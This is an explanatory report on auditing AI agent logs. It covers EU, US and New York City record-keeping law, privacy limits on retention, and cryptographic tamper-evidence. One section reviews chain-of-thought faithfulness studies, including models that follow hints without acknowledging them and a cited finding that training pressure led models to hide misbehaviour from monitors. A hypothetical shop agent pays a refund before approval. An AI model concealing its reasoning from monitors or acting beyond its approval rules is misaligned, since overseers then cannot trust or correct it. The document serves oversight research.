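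*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) concludes on legal grounds that a record can satisfy the letter of a logging duty and still be unable to support a finding that effective human oversight was possible. Similarly, in the hospital scenario, reviewers can learn little from a doctor's signature on a note unless they know how much of the draft the doctor changed.

There is a strong case for recording something about human involvement, but a less developed one for these six fields. The ICML paper illustrates them with an invented hiring process and the Air Canada chatbot dispute. These examples can show where the fields might help, but not whether auditors reach better verdicts with them. Some of the fields also contain conclusions. Someone has to infer from events that a system's "observed role" was to decide, and a mistaken inference would then appear in the log as fact. The company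 could instead record when the recruiter opened each application, what the screen displayed and what the recruiter changed. The auditor could then infer the system's role from evidence such as the 200 confirmations taking four minutes, or 1.2 seconds each.

Those same records would let the employer track how fast each recruiter works, which is one of the drawbacks of recording more. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that faced a similar problem. Its new logging tool let developers trace what the company's AI features had done, but it identified only the customer organisation, not the individual who had checked a result. To record who had checked a result, the company would have had to change its login and logging systems, and it might have run into data privacy concerns.

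Operators can sometimes collect less data and still check a rule. Rule C only requires knowing whether two addresses match, so the shop could store a coded version of each address, produced with a secret key, and compare the codes. But if the shop later forbade sending receipts to addresses at certain domains, it couldn't tell from the codes which past emails had gone there. Nian and colleagues list redaction, encryption and selective recording as ways to protect privacy, but say they haven't established which of these keep enough detail for an audit. A sensible minimum is to record every field that an existing rule needs, and to keep fuller records of actions that could do serious harm.

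### Is a model's written reasoning good evidence of why it acted?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep this text for investigators. If the shop's agent wrote "approval is pending but the customer is angry, so I'll pay now", the text would seem to tell an auditor why the agent paid. Researchers repeatedly tested whether such text can be trusted in 2025 and 2026.

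Researchers often add a hint to a question to test whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints, such as a suggestion that a professor favours a certain answer. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the hinted answer, so the hint had very probably influenced it. Young then used another model to judge whether the written reasoning in these cases acknowledged the hint as a reason for the answer. The share that did ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% depending on the model. For hints that appealed to someone's opinion, the share across all models was 53.9%.

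By a keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the final answers that users would see. An operator that stores only the answers would lose most of these acknowledgements.

The keyword count is higher than the judge's figures because it applies a looser test. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates of 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7%. The gap was widest for hints about someone's opinion, where a method that mostly looked for mentions of the hint gave 97.3% and the stricter judge gave 53.9%. One model ranked first by one method and seventh by another. A model can mention a professor's view in passing and then give a different reason for its choice, so auditors who read reasoning need to decide in advance whether that counts as an admission.

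It is harder still to tell which part of the reasoning mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this by rerunning models from many points in their own reasoning. If s is the text so far and a is the next step, the importance of the step is its "advantage":

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the probability that the model reaches its original final answer when it continues from s, and Q(s, a) is the same probability after step a is added. Du and colleagues estimated both from 50 continuations at each point. In one geometry problem, the model looked for its own mistake in two steps that were worded almost alike. One step left the probability unchanged, while the other raised it from about 52% to about 94%.

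The researchers then asked other models to pick out the important steps from the text. Without special training, the best of these judges scored about one-ninth of the maximum that measurement noise would allow. Training raised scores to about half of that maximum when the final answer was wrong, but only to 10% to 20% when it was right. The main tests used small models on mathematics, so the figures may not apply to a customer support agent. The results do suggest that an auditor shouldn't assume that a persuasive sentence in the reasoning caused the refund.

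Some of the recorded reasoning may come after the model has made its decision. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared when nine models settled on an answer internally with when the answer appeared in their reasoning. The two often differed, and in the most common mismatch, the model kept reasoning after it had settled.

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (August 2025), METR, a group that evaluates AI models, argues that written reasoning is best understood as a scratchpad that helps a model with memory and planning, and that it can be useful without recording every influence. METR gave models clues to questions they couldn't otherwise answer. According to its *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect the clue's use.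 *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) attributes part of the apparent unfaithfulness of written reasoning to incompleteness, since a model may leave out one influence while describing others accurately.

These results are compatible. Choosing the answer a professor prefers takes no working out, so a model can do it without writing anything down. A long plan to get around a restriction is more likely to leave traces in the record. Auditors should therefore treat an explicit admission as a valuable lead and the lack of one as only weak evidence that the model did nothing wrong, especially for simple influences. They should be even more careful if the developer trained the model against suspicious reasoning. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which strong pressure of that kind led models to hide misbehaviour.

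The verdicts on rules A, B and C don't depend on the agent's motive, but the verdict on a rule such as "never refuse a refund because of the customer's nationality" does. To check that rule, the auditor could rerun the agent many times with only the nationality changed and compare the refusal rates. This is possible only if the log holds the full prompt, the tool results, the model version and the settings, and the operator can still run that version.

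### How common are the gaps?

Few studies directly measure how well agents record their actions. Nian and colleagues offer a substitute, a scan of six open-source agent projects: OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. Their tool, Agent Audit, searches a project's code for patterns associated with security flaws, without running the code. It reported 617 findings and classed 269 (44%) as critical. In 64% of the findings, an agent's tool accepted input from the language model without checking it, which could allow an attacker to run commands or extract data.

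Nian and colleagues argue that projects with such basic security flaws are unlikely to meet the stricter demands of an audit. This is a plausible guess about engineering habits, but a tool that runs any command it receives may still log every command in full, and a well-protected tool may log nothing. The scan didn't check how many actions appear in these projects' logs or which fields survive, and Nian and colleagues describe it as proxy evidence.

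The 617 findings may include many false positives. Only 134 were in the tool's highest confidence tier. When Nian and colleagues ran a later version on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, automatic sorting classed 615 of 680 raw findings as likely false positives, mostly because the tool had flagged permissions that OpenClaw grants to its extensions on purpose. The six open-source projects may have a different false positive rate. They are also weak evidence about commercial agents, whose operators may keep internal logs that outsiders never see. A direct test would be to run each agent on tasks with known actions, then count how many of those actions and how many of the fields required by the rules an auditor could recover from the log.

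## Which records does the law require, and what limits keeping them?

The European Union's AI Act is the main general law that requires AI systems to keep logs. Its logging duties apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores people for loans. These duties almost certainly wouldn't cover the shop's refund agent, so they would not have required the shop to record where the agent sent the receipt.

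### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The Act divides duties between a system's provider, which develops it or sells it under its own name, and its deployer, which uses it.

Article 12 governs how high-risk systems are designed. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 12*, they must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to spotting situations in which the system poses a risk or has changed substantially, helping the provider follow the system after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use. For most systems, the article does not specify which fields the log must contain.

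The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database of wanted people. For these systems the log must contain at least:

- the start and end of each use
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

Even a log containing everything on this list would not be enough to check some rules. The list requires input data only when a search produced a match, so an auditor with no other records couldn't measure how often the system failed to recognise someone who was in the database. It also requires the log to identify the people who checked a match, but not to record what they decided.

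Article 19 (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*) requires providers to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. Paragraph 6 of the European Commission's text of *Article 26* gives deployers the same duty. The duties cover only logs under the provider's or deployer's control, and other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, can override them.

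Who controls the log depends on how the deployer runs the system. A vendor of applicant-ranking software may hold the entire log if an employer uses the software as an online service, but none of it if the employer runs the software on its own servers. The minimum retention period can also end before someone complains. If the software ranked an applicant last in January and the applicant complained in September, both companies might already have deleted the log, perhaps lawfully.

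Read literally, the articles also do not require a deployer to leave logging switched on. Article 12 requires that the system be able to record events, and Articles 19 and 26(6) require companies to keep whatever logs it generates. However, deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use, which could require them to keep logging on.

Article 72 comes closest to requiring a log audit. The European Commission's text of *Article 72* requires a provider to collect and analyse data on its system's performance throughout the system's lifetime, and to use them to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. Logs are an obvious source of these data. But the provider carries out the evaluation itself, and it checks the system against the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight, rather than a deployer's own rules.

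According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a provider must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The article doesn't mention logs, but this restriction helps an auditor who wants to rerun the system as it was.

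### When the duties start

The duties in Articles 12, 19 and 26 haven't started yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives their start date as 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027.

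Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* traces the postponement. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, agreed on fixed dates on 7 May 2026, and both institutions adopted the change in June. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first duties would have applied. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to the late arrival of technical standards and of the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

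Under the amended Article 111, the rules apply to a system first sold before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the regulation's preamble, selling one unit before that date extends this exemption to later units of the same type and model. A vendor that sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same design without the required logging. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030.

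It is less clear whether Articles 72 and 73 apply yet, because they fall outside the part of the Act that was postponed. Digital Policy Alert reads them as applying since 2 August 2026, but the European Commission doesn't list them among the rules it began to enforce that day. Either way, they can hardly have much effect yet, because the article that defines high-risk systems is postponed and Article 72 has providers evaluate compliance with requirements that don't yet apply.

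### What the Act leaves open

Article 12 states the purposes of logging but doesn't list the fields a log must contain, so providers will look to technical standards for those. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft and that a European companion, prEN 18229-1, had gone out for comment, so neither was final. The European standards bodies' listing, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, gives a planned publication date of 30 May 2027, about six months before the first logging duties begin. A provider that follows the European standard could benefit from a legal presumption that it complies with the Act.

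VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) describes an earlier draft of ISO/IEC 24970 clause by clause. Under that draft, routine operation, automated checks and human interventions all trigger logging. For errors, the log must record the failed operation, any retries and fallbacks, and the recovery steps. An auditor could use those entries to tell an automatic retry from a second decision to pay a refund. The draft also covers who may read, write or delete logs. It sets no fixed schema, so two vendors could both follow the standard and produce logs with different fields. It also doesn't require logs to show how a person and the system shared a decision, an omission the ICML paper criticised in Article 12.

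The Act also doesn't require an independent auditor to check the logs after a system goes into use. Some high-risk systems need an outside assessment, but that takes place before sale. The AI Office is the Commission body that supervises certain systems, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The 2026 amendments now allow it to appoint independent auditors, order access to a system, and order a company to retain data.

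These powers last for five years after an infringement, ten times the minimum period for keeping logs. If an investigation starts in the third year, the logs may still exist only because the company chose to keep them longer than required or received a retention order in time.

### State laws in the United States

California, New York and Illinois regulate companies that develop the most capable models, whatever customers use them for. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis of the state's SB 53, lists the main duties of large developers. They must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, disclose transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. The statute's retention period applies to documents, and requires a developer that redacts something from a published document to keep the unredacted information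 for five years.

New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also use much the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain that the Illinois law requires large developers to retain an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The other two laws lack this duty. The audits begin on 1 January 2028, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

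| Law | In force | Deadline for reporting critical incidents | Independent audit | Must developers keep interaction logs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Yearly from 2028 | No |

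The Illinois law has retention rules, but LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) describes them as covering the results of the audits. Auditors may still need logs, depending on what the developer has promised. Before the governor signed the bill, Akerman described the audits as a check on whether developers follow their own stated protocols. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that staff will review every serious alert about its internal agents within a day. An auditor would need the alerts and the review times to check that. If the developer promises only that a committee will meet each quarter, the minutes would be enough, so a developer can make its audits less demanding by promising less.

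### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an audit based on past decisions. An employer that relies heavily on software to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must have had an independent auditor test the software for bias within the past year and must publish a summary of the results. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two:

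impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and the software advances 60 of the men and 36 of the women. The selection rates are 30% and 24%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.24 ÷ 0.30 = 0.80. If the software scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces each group's selection rate with the share of that group that scored above the median for the whole sample.

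For this, the auditor needs only each applicant's group and result, and doesn't have to read the applications. If the employer lacks enough historical data, the auditor may use test data but must explain why.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. US agencies that enforce employment law have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but an employer with a ratio of 0.5 can comply with Local Law 144 by publishing it. The ratio also can't show whether the groups differ because the software is biased or because the applicants differ in some qualification that the job requires.

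Missing data can make the ratio almost meaningless. Suppose another 50 people applied without stating their sex, and the software advanced 20 of them. If those 20 were all men and the other 30 were all women, the women's selection rate would be 36 ÷ 180, or 20%, and the men's would be 80 ÷ 220, or about 36%. The women's ratio would then fall to 0.55. If instead the 20 were all women and the other 30 were all men, women would have the higher selection rate and a ratio of 1. The city requires the summary to state how many people the calculation left out because their category was unknown, so readers can at least see how much data is missing.

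In ABA Journal's *Beyond the Hype*, two lawyers who audit AI systems write that such gaps are common because companies avoid collecting data on race or ethnicity to protect privacy. They suggest estimating race or ethnicity from surnames and postcodes, a method long used in consumer finance. The city's guidance doesn't allow such estimates in Local Law 144 audits.

An audit published by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025 found that the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law poorly. The department received only two complaints about hiring software in two years. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, operators misdirected three-quarters of them. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

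Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found 18 published audits. The other 373 employers may not have broken the law, because each employer decides whether its software plays a large enough part in its decisions for the law to apply. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer ignored the law or never needed an audit. To find out, the city would need records of how recruiters used the software's rankings.

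### An older model from finance

Financial regulators have dealt with similar problems for decades, and their rules are much more specific than Article 12. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 requires broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for customers or themselves) to keep copies of all business-related communications for at least three years. The rule would probably cover a brokerage chatbot's messages to customers about trades.

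EU rules on algorithmic trading set stricter record-keeping requirements for high-frequency trading firms, which must record every order in time sequence, including cancelled orders, and keep the records for five years. Their clocks must stay within 100 microseconds of the official time so that a regulator can put orders from different firms in sequence.

US brokers must also review the records they keep. The industry's self-regulator, FINRA, requires each firm to have procedures for reviewing its staff's correspondence, but lets the firm concentrate on the riskiest messages. Penalties can be large even without proof that customers lost money. In September 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission announced penalties of more than $1.1 billion against 16 firms whose staff had discussed business on personal devices without preserving the messages.

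Regulators could write such precise rules partly because an order to buy shares has the same few fields at every firm. A law for AI systems in general has to cover both a face-recognition camera and a loan model, whose records have hardly any fields in common. Legislators could still set detailed requirements for one use at a time, as they did for remote biometric identification.

### Duties to delete

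Data protection law, by contrast, limits what companies may keep. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the principle of *data minimisation* allows an organisation to hold only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. The principle of *storage limitation* allows it to keep that data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires. The possibility of a future audit is a weak justification for keeping every conversation forever.

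A provider with a duty under Article 19 can use that duty as its legal basis for keeping a log for six months. The shop has no such duty, so it would probably have to argue that it has a legitimate interest in checking its agent that outweighs its customers' interest in privacy. The argument is fairly strong for the amount and time of a refund, and weaker for a message in which a customer explains that they need the money because they are ill. The shop could reasonably keep the refund details for years and delete the message after a few months.

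Customers may also ask the shop to erase their data. The GDPR makes exceptions, for instance where the law requires the shop to keep the data or where the shop needs it for a legal claim. Where no exception applies, an auditor may find that transcripts from the customers who complained most are missing, because those customers were also the most likely to ask for erasure.

Amendments to the European Union's AI Act allow companies to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct certain kinds of bias, but only if other data would not suffice. Companies must not give other parties access to the sensitive data, and must delete them once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. An outside auditor might therefore have to send the company a program to run and accept the totals the company returns, and nobody could repeat the calculation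 once the data were deleted.

Contracts can also limit what is kept. Some business customers buy access to a model under a zero-retention agreement, in which the provider promises not to store their inputs or outputs. A law firm might insist on one to protect its clients' secrets. The provider then has no transcripts to audit, and the only logs are those the customer keeps on its own systems.

### The dispute over ChatGPT conversations

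A copyright case tested how far a company can keep a promise to delete records. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, arguing that the companies had trained models on its articles without permission and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduced them. The newspaper and other publishers wanted to examine users' conversations to find out how often this happened.

OpenAI's policy was to erase a conversation within 30 days of the user deleting it. The publishers argued that people who had used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete the evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise have deleted.

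The order covered consumer accounts, free and paid, and many businesses that used OpenAI's models through its programming interface. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy commitments to people who were not involved in the lawsuit. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. The general duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved. According to OpenAI, the order never affected customers with zero-retention agreements, because there was no data to preserve.

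The parties then disputed which conversations OpenAI had to disclose. The publishers asked for 120 million, and OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million. OpenAI later proposed to search that sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work, arguing that at least 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case. In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million after removing identifying details, and Judge Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

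By OpenAI's figure, a search would have left at most about 2,000 relevant conversations. The publishers could have read them all, but could not have verified that the search had caught everything. To work out how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, they would have had to trust that the search had correctly excluded the other 19,998,000. The judge accepted that conversations without any copied text could also matter, because they were relevant to OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair.

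OpenAI had a reasonable point about privacy, because a complete conversation can reveal far more about a person than a single question and answer. Judge Wang relied on three protections: the sample was a small fraction of the tens of billions of stored conversations, OpenAI would strip out identifying details, and a court order restricted who could see the rest. An ordinary log audit could use all three, but it would have no judge to enforce them, so the operator and auditor would have to write them into their contract.

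### Checking rules with less personal data

An operator can reduce the conflict by changing what it keeps. *Redaction* removes personal details, for example by replacing each name and address with a blank. *Pseudonymisation* replaces each detail with a code, and the same detail always gets the same code. *Aggregation* keeps only totals, such as the number of refunds per week. Each makes different rules uncheckable. For the shop, the effects would be roughly these:

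| Rule | Redacted transcripts | Pseudonymised transcripts | Totals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no refund above $200 before approval | Checkable | Checkable | Uncheckable |
| B: every complaint is eventually answered | Checkable if complaint numbers remain | Checkable, even across several conversations | Uncheckable |
| C: customer data goes only to the address on the account | Uncheckable | Checkable if both addresses were coded the same way | Uncheckable |
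| D: replies are courteous and accurate | Courtesy mostly checkable, accuracy only in part | Courtesy mostly checkable, accuracy only in part | Uncheckable |
| Similar complaints get similar treatment, whatever the customer's name | Uncheckable | Uncheckable unless the shop also keeps each customer's group | Partly checkable if the totals are split by group |

Totals are weak evidence about individual cases. In a week with 100 complaints and 100 replies, one customer may have received two replies and another none, so the matching totals don't establish compliance with rule B. Totals suit rules about groups, and the impact ratio in Local Law 144 can be calculated from them alone. But an auditor can't tell from totals whether two rejected applicants had similar qualifications.

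Operators can also aggregate free text. A language model can summarise each conversation in a sentence and sort the summaries into topics, so that analysts read only the topics and their sizes. To prevent anyone from recognising an individual, the operator might hide every topic with fewer than, say, 50 conversations. If the agent insulted 20 customers in a month, the report would then omit the insults, so the method is better at finding common problems than rare violations.

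Redaction and pseudonyms don't guarantee anonymity, because people reveal who they are in what they write. In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million search queries with a number in place of each user's name. Within days, New York Times reporters identified one woman from her searches about her town and people with her surname. A customer who tells the shop's agent about a rare illness and a local school could be just as easy to find.

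This is also why pseudonymised logs generally remain personal data under the GDPR for a company that holds the key. They may not be personal data for an outside auditor who receives the codes without the key. In September 2025, in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal for every recipient, because that depends on whether the recipient could reasonably identify the people concerned. An auditor may well be unable to identify anyone from a table of refund amounts and coded addresses, but full conversations carry a higher risk of identification.

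The shop could also check its rules before deleting the data. Every night, a program could compare the two addresses for rule C, store the verdict and erase the addresses. But if the program contained a mistake, such as treating two flats in one building as the same address, next year's auditor would have hundreds of wrong verdicts and no addresses to correct them with.

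## How can an auditor tell whether a log is complete and unaltered?

Suppose someone at the shop edits the log before the auditor arrives and changes the $340 refund to $190. Rule A covers only refunds above $200, so the log no longer shows a breach. Someone could also have turned logging off for an hour, or the agent could have recorded an approval that nobody gave. Cryptography can reveal changes to entries that the system has already stored, such as the edited refund. The auditor needs records from elsewhere to find actions that never reached the log or entries that were false from the start.

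### Hash chains

A *hash function* turns any piece of data into a short code of fixed length, called its hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and even a small change gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find two pieces of data that share a hash.

Storing each entry's hash beside it would achieve little, because an editor could recompute the hash after changing the entry. A *hash chain* instead puts the hash of each entry inside the next one. If e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the contents of three entries and H is the hash function, the hashes are

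h₁ = H(e₁), h₂ = H(e₂, h₁), h₃ = H(e₃, h₂)

The table shows a chain made from three of the shop's entries. The four-character hashes are invented, and real ones are much longer.

| Entry | Previous hash stored inside it | Its own hash | Its own hash after the edit and a full rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent requests approval | none | 5b1e | 5b1e |
| 2. Agent refunds $340 (edited to $190) | 5b1e | c927 | 08d4 |
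| 3. Approval arrives | c927 (08d4 after the rebuild) | e63a | 71bf |

If the editor changes only the amount, entry 2 hashes to 08d4 while entry 3 still contains c927. An auditor who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch. The editor can remove the mismatch by writing 08d4 into entry 3, but that changes the hash of entry 3 from e63a to 71bf. In a longer log, the editor would have to update every later entry too. Entry 1 keeps its hash because it doesn't depend on later entries.

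An operator who holds the whole chain can edit an entry and use a short program to recompute the hashes from that entry onward. Every hash then matches again, so an auditor who has only the log can't detect the edit.

The remedy is a *checkpoint*, a copy of the newest hash held by someone the operator doesn't control. If the shop's bank had received e63a on the day of the refund, the auditor would recompute the chain, get 71bf, and know that someone had changed the log. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source recorder for AI agents that uses this method. An outside witness periodically stores the newest hash and the number of entries, so an operator can't delete a day's entries and recompute the chain undetected. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a permission system for agents, likewise states that only an external checkpoint can expose a rewrite of the system's entire log.

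A checkpoint covers only the entries that came before it. If the shop submits one every midnight, someone can still rewrite the entry for Tuesday morning's refund on Tuesday afternoon.

### Signatures and the four integrity levels

A *digital signature* ties data to a particular key. The signer uses a private key to produce the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the payment service signs its confirmation of a refund, the shop can't alter the amount without invalidating the signature. But if the shop signs its own log, it can edit an entry and sign the log again.

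Nian and colleagues grade the integrity of a log on four levels:

- Level 0, none: anyone with access can change entries without detection.
- Level 1, append-only: the system doesn't let anyone delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography links them.
- Level 2, hash-chained: changing one entry breaks the links after it.
- Level 3, signed: a third party can check the signatures without relying on the original system.

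Only two of the earlier approaches they surveyed offered tamper-evident or cryptographic protection. The levels are useful for describing a log, but they leave out who controls the keys and checkpoints. A log that the shop signs with its own key reaches level 3, even though the shop could rewrite all of it. A level 2 log whose newest hash goes to the bank every hour would be better evidence in a dispute with the shop. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly argues that an auditor still has to trust the operator if an append-only log sits inside the operator's own systems.

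A signature on a log can't reveal changes made before the log was signed. If a company keeps its entries in an ordinary database until December and signs them then, the signature can't reveal an edit made in July.

The right protection depends on who might tamper with the log. In the late 1990s, Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, designed a log for a machine that an intruder might take over. The machine shares a secret starting key, A₀, with a trusted computer. It uses the key Aⱼ to authenticate entry j, computes the next key as

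Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ)

and then erases Aⱼ. An intruder who arrives after entry 100 can steal the current key but can't run the hash function backwards to recover earlier ones, and so can't forge the first hundred entries. The trusted computer can recompute every key from A₀ and check them all. An intruder can still delete entries, but the trusted computer will notice when it next examines the log.

This scheme relies on the machine erasing its old keys, but a dishonest operator could keep a copy of A₀ and forge any entry. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) therefore assumes that the log keeper may be dishonest from the first entry. In its design, the log keeper signs and publishes a new checkpoint after each entry, and outside auditors repeatedly demand proof that the checkpoints are consistent.

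### Merkle trees

Checking a hash chain is slow if the auditor wants only one entry, because the proof has to run through all the entries between that one and the checkpoint. A *Merkle tree* shortens the proof by combining hashes in pairs. Let a, b, c and d be the hashes of four entries. The log keeper hashes a with b, hashes c with d, and then hashes the two results together:

root = H(H(a, b), H(c, d))

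Suppose the refund is the second entry and the shop has given its bank a copy of the root. To prove that the refund is in the log, the shop gives the auditor the refund entry, the hash a, and the combined hash H(c, d). The auditor hashes the refund to get b, computes H(a, b), combines that with H(c, d), and compares the result with the bank's copy of the root. The auditor never sees the contents of the other three entries, which is useful if they concern other customers.

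Doubling the length of the log adds one hash to the proof. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach produced a 3-kilobyte proof, whereas a classic hash chain might need 800 megabytes.

Their tree also makes it possible to prove that an older checkpoint and a newer one agree about the events they share. Without such a proof, the shop could keep two internally consistent logs, one with the refund and one without, and give them to different auditors. The auditors need to compare checkpoints, or the shop needs to publish each checkpoint where everyone gets the same one. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, works on this principle. It protects billions of certificates, according to *Right to History* (2026).

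A log's safeguards against tampering work only if someone checks them. Crosby and Wallach point out that if a log keeper knows nobody will audit a checkpoint, it can tamper with the entries that only that checkpoint protects.

### A recorder for AI agents

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines these methods in a working prototype. For each action, the recorder stores details such as the agent's proposal, the approval, the command that ran and its effects. Before hashing each event, the recorder converts it into a standard sequence of bytes, because two programs could otherwise write the same event slightly differently and get different hashes.

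The recorder then chains the events and groups them into batches, each with its own Merkle tree. If Mₜ is the root for batch t, the recorder computes

Rₜ = H(Mₜ, Rₜ₋₁)

and posts Rₜ to a public blockchain. A missing batch breaks the sequence of roots. The blockchain receives only hashes, so the contents of the events stay private.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested four kinds of tampering at ten positions in an artificial log of 10,000 events. The table gives the share that the verifier detected.

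| Tampering | Plain log | With hash chain | With Merkle batches added | With outside checkpoints added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Presenting a second, consistent history | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed edits and deletions only when they affected the last event, because no later event contained its hash. The Merkle batches detected those changes because the recorder had already sealed the event's hash in its batch. Only the outside checkpoints detected a second history. These results follow from the mathematics, so they mainly confirm that the prototype works as designed. They don't measure how often a skilled insider would succeed by stealing keys or delaying checkpoints.

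More frequent checkpoints leave less time for undetected changes but cost more. At one event per second, a checkpoint every 100 events leaves a window of 100 seconds. At the fees Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed for a low-cost blockchain, this costs about $2.30 per 100,000 events, compared with about $23 for a checkpoint every ten events. *Mandato* (2026), another design for agents, uses a timestamping authority instead of a blockchain to date its checkpoints. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of service may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have agreed on it beforehand.

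Removing an entry from a tamper-evident log breaks the chain, so a system that must delete personal data needs a way to clear an entry's contents and keep the rest. *aiAuthZ* does this by chaining hashes of the contents instead of the contents themselves. After the retention period, the system clears the encrypted contents, keeps the hashes and adds an entry recording the deletion, so the chain can still be verified. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a similar method, but caution that whether it satisfies the GDPR depends partly on whether the remaining data can be linked to a person.

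### Finding what the log omits

An unaltered log may still be incomplete. If the agent pays a refund through a route that bypasses the recorder, the chain contains no gap, because no entry was ever created. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their recorder's aims. *Mandato* claims that an auditor can verify "completeness and integrity without trusting the operator", but its checkpoints can establish only that no entries have disappeared after being recorded.

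Sequence numbers reveal some losses. If the log goes from entry 41 to entry 43, entry 42 is missing, perhaps because a network failure lost it. *aiAuthZ* reports such gaps separately from altered entries, which helps the auditor tell a loss from an edit. An operator could renumber the entries to hide the gap, but the log would then contradict an earlier checkpoint.

Start and end markers help detect a log that stops early. The shop's log ends after a customer's second complaint, at entry 8. Without an end marker, the auditor can't tell whether the agent was still due to reply or the recorder crashed before storing the reply. Schneier and Kelsey's design begins each log by registering it with the trusted computer and ends it with a timestamped closing entry. An intruder can't delete the whole file and pretend it never existed, or cut off the end and forge an earlier closing entry.

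Neither numbers nor markers help if the software discards events before numbering them. Operators often set logging software to keep only a sample of sessions, because storing everything is expensive. Suppose the shop keeps a random 10% of sessions, and its agent paid five early refunds in five different sessions. The chance that none of them reaches the log is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

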